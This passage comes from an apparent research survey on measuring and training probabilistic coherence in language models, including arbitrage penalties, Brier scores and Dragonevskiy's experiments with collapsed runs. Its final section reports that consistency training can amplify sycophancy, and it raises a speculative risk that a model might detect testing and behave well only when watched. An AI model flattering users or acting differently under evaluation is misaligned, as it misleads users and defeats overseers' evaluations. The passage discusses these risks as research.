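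Models could fail this test even if they speak and act on the same beliefs. If a stated probability is a noisy report of a belief, a decision based on that belief will add information. The test also requires the true diagnoses as labels, although it rests on an if-and-only-if result.

The same models also broke the rule that Paleka and colleagues used to repair forecasts. Under this rule, the chance that a patient is ill should equal the average of the chance if some further fact is true and the chance if it is false, weighted by how likely each case is. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, because an agent can act on its stated probability for each patient even if that probability is inconsistent with its probabilities for related events.

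*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) assumes that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, then estimates the utility function that each model approximately follows when deciding whether to accept contracts. All the estimated functions are risk-averse. They describe the models' choices usefully, but the paper doesn't test whether those choices satisfy a set of axioms that would guarantee an exact fit.

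SARSEU would test beliefs and utility together without labels or stated probabilities. In August 2026 Andrews wrote that tests of this kind on language models "appear not to exist". Buchanan and Foster describe their portfolios by average return and risk, not by the payoff in each state, so the portfolios can't be used for such a test.

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also study beliefs and decisions together, but don't test SARSEU. They asked models 16 questions about each case in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers, then used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared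 with 50% for guessing.

The tests also present the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains 2 points for a success and loses 1 for a failure. All three imply the same threshold for someone who maximizes the expected score. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest were largely consistent.

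Because these predictions succeed, it is reasonable to describe a capable model as having a degree of belief about a case. But each case involves only one unknown event, so the method can't test whether the probabilities of several events add up. Its success is therefore compatible with the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found.

### Whose coherence is it?

A person answering 14 questions can usually remember the earlier answers, but a language model answering them in 14 separate sessions can't. One might therefore compare the model to 14 people with the same education. Each person could have a coherent view even if combining one answer from each gave an incoherent set.

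Incoherence in a model's probabilities could arise because each session gives a coherent list, but the lists differ between sessions. Averaging enough answers to each question would then remove the incoherence, because an average of coherent lists is always coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five answers reduced the incoherence only a little. The model gave nearly the same answer to each question every time, and its answers to different questions conflicted in the same way.

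The session can affect answers more in other models. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. The preceding reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The answers also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. An evaluator who collects one answer from each session may therefore be combining different views.

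Averaging preferences across sessions can create a contradiction that no single session contains. Suppose that in each session a model randomly adopts one of the three rankings of coffee, milk and tea that produced a cycle under majority voting. Its preferences are transitive within every session, but over many sessions it makes each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time. An evaluator who counts any majority as a preference will find a cycle, while one who requires 70% agreement will find no preferences between the drinks. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues more generally that variable answers aren't irrational by themselves, and that an evaluator needs a standard for how one-sided they must be before they count as a preference.

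Evaluators also disagree about how to treat the order of options. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. *Sparks of Rationality* would count this as a failure of completeness, because the choice changes when the options are reversed. Buchanan and Foster average the two orders before testing most of their axioms, which would make the same model look indifferent. Averaging is sensible for estimating an underlying preference, but a user sees the options in only one order, so the averaged score may not describe the choices any user gets.

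Assigned roles raise a similar problem, so Andrews would use a single role for each batch of questions. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. A model that scores well in one role may therefore score worse in another, even if the evaluator never compares answers between roles.

Whether to test coherence within a session or across sessions depends on how people will use the model. If a company uses one model to quote odds to thousands of customers, a bettor can make a sure profit by combining inconsistent quotes from different sessions, even if each session is coherent, so the company should test answers from separate sessions together. For a patient who discusses a diagnosis in one long conversation, it matters more that the answers within that conversation are coherent, including those given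 after new information or an irrelevant remark.

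## What happens when a model is trained on such a penalty?

A model can pass many coherence checks without learning anything. If it gives every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5, the two always sum to 1. It can also pass by giving each of the four ranges of stock returns a probability of ¼, each pair of ranges ½ and each group of three ¾. If it always spends the same share of its budget on each good, its CCEI is 1, and if it always buys equal numbers of rain and dry tickets, its choices satisfy SARSEU.

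These habits aren't irrational, since a forecaster who knows nothing about an event may reasonably answer 0.5. But training that rewards only coherence doesn't favour informed answers over uninformed ones, and uninformed answers are easier to keep consistent.

### Confidence without truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, met this problem in an earlier setting. They left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The probe receives each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and outputs probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training minimizes

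[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. That includes answering 0.5 and 0.5 to every question, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which gives those answers a penalty of 0.25. The probe, trained without labels, reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias.

However, confident and coherent answers can still be wrong. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. The probe outputs 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second if the feature is present, and the reverse if it is absent, which makes both terms of the penalty zero. To test this, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews.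 The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs they identified the added word perfectly.

The confidence term is also unsuitable for forecasts. For a fair coin, it gives the honest answers of 0.5 and 0.5 a penalty of 0.25, but gives complete certainty about heads no penalty.

### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions

Dragonevskiy trained language models directly on a Dutch-book penalty, and suggests why they need one. Language models first learn to predict text. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who says a certain bridge is safe, and half from an author who says it isn't. Also suppose the first author wrote 80% of the formal text and 20% of the informal text. A perfect predictor will give "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one.

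A bettor can buy a ticket on the bridge at 20 cents and sell one at 80 cents. This earns 60 cents, or 0.3 per unit of stake, whether or not the bridge is safe. Style is evidence about which author is writing, so the predictor hasn't made a mistake. But a user's choice to ask formally is not evidence about the bridge. More text of the same kind would only teach the model these proportions more exactly. Dragonevskiy concludes that training needs an additional term that compares answers across contexts.

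### The first experiment

Dragonevskiy's penalty covers two kinds of contradiction. If a model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, the arbitrage profit is |p + q − 1|/2. If it gives the same claim probability p in a Russian question format and q in an English one, the profit is |p − q|/2. The probabilities come from the weight the model puts on each possible first word of its answer, so the trainer can differentiate the penalty directly, without the reinforcement learning that written answers would require.

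Dragonevskiy trained a control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions correctly, and another version on the same material with the penalty added to the training objective. Dragonevskiy ran each kind of training four times with different random seeds, then tested the resulting models on new claims and on chains such as "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cal, so is Ann older than Cal?"

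| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The penalty nearly removed the typical contradiction between a claim and its negation, while training on facts alone made such contradictions worse. But the penalized model was less accurate than the control on average, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. One run was about as accurate as the control, with 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chains, while two others fell to chance on the chains.

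Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model answered 0.5 to everything. In the other, its answers were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer tracked the truth, much as a probe can track "Banana" with complete confidence instead of the truth. The factual questions in the training objective did not prevent either collapse.

### Adding a score for known facts

The second experiment added a Brier score for claims whose truth was known and for their negations. It did not apply this score to claims about fictional things, since 0.5 is a reasonable answer to them.

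Dragonevskiy reduced the arbitrage penalty's weight from 1 to 0.3 and used ten runs. The median profit on negations fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a new control group. Accuracy was slightly higher than the control group's on facts (84.8% against 83.2%) and lower on chains (91.4% against 94.0%). Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one scored 84% on chains, just below the required 85%.

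Four further runs kept the Brier score but restored the penalty's original weight of 1. They averaged 95.1% on chains, so the smaller weight doesn't explain the improvement. But in the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also began testing accuracy and coherence on separate questions every 200 steps, and at the end kept the version of the model with the best combined score. This avoids collapsed versions whenever an earlier one scored better, so we can't tell how much of the added stability came from the Brier score.

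Unlike the arbitrage penalty, the Brier score needs labels. The experiment therefore suggests that a trainer who uses an arbitrage penalty will also want some questions with known answers.

### Which term removed the contradictions?

In a later experiment, Dragonevskiy dropped the arbitrage penalty and kept the Brier score:

| Measure | Control | Brier score only | Brier score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
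| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Training on the Brier score alone reduced contradictions on negations by a factor of 2.4, because pushing a claim's probability towards 1 and its negation's towards 0 also pushes their sum towards 1. Adding the penalty reduced these contradictions by a further factor of about 80. The Brier score alone didn't improve consistency across formats, so the improvement there came from the penalty.

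Repairing the answers afterwards takes less compute than training. Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, which raised accuracy on the negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on pairs of formats from 50.0% to 46.8%. Accuracy can fall even though moving to the nearest coherent list is guaranteed to improve the Brier score, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an answer falls. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it 0.55 in one format and 0.35 in the other. Averaging them makes both answers 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605, but the number of correct answers falls from one to none.

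A second model family, Phi-3.5, gave similar results over six runs. The penalty roughly halved the mean profit across formats, from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82.2%, against 77.6% in the control. The median profit on negations rounded to zero in every run, but the mean was still 0.076, down from 0.221. The typical pair had become almost perfectly coherent, but some pairs were still badly incoherent. A trainer should therefore check the mean or the worst cases as well as the median.

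### Larger models and excessive confidence

The same settings worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Over four runs, the median profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, and the mean profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. The second drop was just short of the twofold reduction Dragonevskiy had required in advance. In one run, accuracy on facts collapsed to 51.3%, and another run narrowly failed the stability standard.

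Dragonevskiy then tried a smaller weight on the penalty and, separately, a larger weight on the Brier score, with two runs each. None of the four runs collapsed, and all had 76% to 80% accuracy on facts and at least 98% on chains. Four runs are too few to show how often collapse would occur, but they suggest that the weights need adjusting for each model size.

Another problem with larger models, seen before any of this training, is that they can be almost certain of nearly everything. Dragonevskiy tested four models on 600 sets of related claims, using one format at a time. The median profit was 0.024 for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.0001 for the one with 7 billion. The larger model's lower profit may not mean that it is more coherent, because it was almost certain even of claims about fictional things.

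Dragonevskiy measured confidence on a scale based on entropy, where an answer of 0.5 scores 0 and an answer of 0 or 1 scores 1. An answer of 0.95 scores about 0.71. For the larger model, typical scores were close to 1, and even the tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of claim. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real things than fictional ones, so size doesn't inevitably lead to excessive confidence.

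Certainty doesn't guarantee coherence either. When the larger Qwen model compared the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, its median profits on negations and rewordings were 0.43 and 0.48. The maximum is 0.5, which a model reaches when it is certain of two answers that can't both be right. The Qwen model's overall median was low because it combined these failures with many checks that any consistently confident model would pass. An evaluator can expose this by reporting confidence separately for claims the model could know and claims it couldn't.

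### How far do checks on pairs reach?

Even if Dragonevskiy's penalty reached zero, the reverse direction wouldn't guarantee a probability measure. The earlier answers of 0.5 each for Ann, Ben and Cal, the three candidates for one seat, incur no penalty if the model also gives each negation 0.5 and repeats these answers in the other format. The penalty doesn't even cover every pair. A model that gives Ann and Ben 0.9 each, and each negation 0.1, also incurs no penalty, although Ann and Ben can't both win.

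Dragonevskiy places such checks in a hierarchy. At level k, a bettor may combine bets on at most k claims that a known rule of inference connects. Negations and changes of format belong to level 2. Level 3 adds rules that need three claims, such as:

- **Conjunction:** the probability of "P and Q" can't exceed that of P or of Q, or fall short of their sum minus 1.
- **Transitivity:** if Ann being older than Ben has probability p and Ben being older than Cal has probability q, then Ann being older than Cal must have probability at least p + q − 1.

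A bettor at a higher level can do everything a bettor at a lower level can, so the largest sure profit never falls as the level k rises. Checking coherence at a fixed level takes polynomial time, while full coherence can be far harder to check. Dragonevskiy therefore treats coherence as a matter of degree. He predicts that training at one level will carry over to new claims at that level but not to rules from the level above.

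The results only partly fit this prediction. On transitivity, which the penalty never covered, the mean profit in the second experiment was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 with the penalty. All ten penalized runs showed the benefit. On conjunctions, the mean profit in the first experiment was 0.070 before training, 0.118 after training on facts alone and 0.069 with the penalty. Dragonevskiy suggests that coherence spreads to other rules that use the same words, not to a whole level of the hierarchy.

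The evidence for this is limited. A model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the transitivity rule, since 0.5 is more than 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, and the untrained model already violated the rule very little. Still, accuracy stayed high in most of the runs, so collapse to 0.5 can't explain the whole improvement. When Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts after the fact, they found that the improvement did not reliably extend to other checks.

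The penalty's effect carried over to a new wording. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5 on negations that began with the Russian for "it is not the case that" and tested it on "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control. It was below 0.00001 with the trained wording, so a little of what the model learned was specific to that phrase.

All of these tests used sentences built from templates, so the program knew in advance which claims were related. In ordinary text, something has to find the relations first. Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed penalty with a small network that learned to place bets. It chose among four genuine contradictions and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. Without being told which were which, it learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine ones, up from about half. The language model trained against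 it became about as coherent as before, but its accuracy on chains was only 73.5%.

### Training on outcomes

Training a model to forecast well can also make it more coherent, even if the trainer never measures coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news articles into about 52,000 questions with known answers and trained Qwen3-8B on them with reinforcement learning. They then tested the trained model on the ten consistency checks by Paleka and colleagues. The main text reports a 44% improvement on the arbitrage measure, but the detailed results show the average falling from 0.031 to 0.026, about 15%.

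Nine of the ten checks improved, with violations of the rule for "P and Q" falling by 75%. But violations of the negation check rose from 0.043 to 0.063. Better forecasts aren't necessarily more coherent in every respect, because the reward scores each question separately and doesn't compare it with its negation. Dragonevskiy's penalty is most effective at removing contradictions between a question and its negation, so the two kinds of training could complement each other.

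Chandak and colleagues also ran into an uninformative solution, even though they scored answers against the truth. Their model gave one answer and a probability q that it was right. Under a version of the Brier score, a correct answer scored 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scored −q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported with q = 0.1, has an expected score of only 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01, while "Unknown" with q = 0 scores 0. Because guessing added so little to the expected score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

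They fixed this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. This raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly. Rewarding only correctness removes that incentive, and in their tests it led to badly miscalibrated probabilities.

### Training a model to agree with its later answers

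Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained a model for a different kind of consistency. The model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers bring no new evidence about the question, so they shouldn't shift its beliefs in a predictable direction. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 0.6, which would rise to 0.7 if it answered A and fall to 0.45 if it answered something else. The expected probability after its next answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, the same as before. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a martingale.

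In practice, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B so that their early predictions matched their later, more stable ones. This training, which requires no labels, greatly reduced the drift, and accuracy stayed close to what the models achieved when asked the question once.

Calibration didn't improve as consistently. Llama answered three sets of questions before and after this training, given either one or five sample answers to start from. The gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank in four of the six comparisons and grew in two. For instance, it fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on a set of commonsense questions but rose from 0.170 to 0.194 on a set of science questions.

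Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but not sufficient. A model that always gave each of four options a probability of 25% would satisfy it. The property also concerns repeated answers to one question, so it doesn't test whether the probabilities of related events are consistent with each other.

### Training on consistent examples

A trainer can also use a representation theorem to generate training examples instead of building a penalty. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) created 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, their program drew random budget shares and kept the result only if the consumer's whole history still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, a history passes this check if and only if it fits a utility function.

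They used these histories to fine-tune Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, and then had it predict the choices of 154 people in a portfolio experiment. Errors fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five, ten or fifteen choices. Ten-choice forecasts improved for 121 of the 154 people, although only 20 people satisfied GARP exactly.

This is good evidence that the artificial data help the model predict people's choices. It doesn't show that GARP was the reason, because Aguiar and Kashaev compared the fine-tuned model with the original one, not with one trained on artificial consumers who violate GARP. Some of the gain may have come from learning simpler facts, such as that people spend their whole budget and that prices affect what they buy. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model's own choices would be consistent.

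Aguiar and Kashaev chose to generate examples partly because they have doubts about penalties. A penalty may disturb training in unexpected ways, and someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that people's CCEI scores depend heavily on how an experiment is designed. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs support the first two concerns. But generating examples doesn't correct a model that later contradicts itself, so Aguiar and Kashaev regard the two methods as complementary. Andrews proposes penalties for purchases and portfolios but doesn't train a model on them, and Dragonevskiy's experiments cover only stated probabilities.

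### Can consistency training make a model worse?

Dragonevskiy's experiments support the advice of Pres and colleagues to combine consistency training with an objective that rewards useful answers, but they also show that the choice of objective matters. Half of the runs in the first experiment collapsed even though training also rewarded correct answers to factual questions.

Pres and colleagues also suggest limiting how far the model can drift, but this preserves whatever faults it already has. They cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that usually flatters people can become more consistent by flattering everyone. A consistency check can't distinguish this from flattering no one unless it compares answers given to users with different opinions.

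Pres and colleagues also discuss a more speculative risk. Training a model to be consistent across very different situations may lead it to form a stable representation of itself and its usual behaviour, because this is an efficient way to stay consistent. That representation might help the model recognize when people are testing it, and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues respond that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour should be easier to oversee, but they still recommend testing for deception. A penalty on incoherent probabilities for related events probably does little to encourage such a representation, since a model can avoid the penalty without describing itself.
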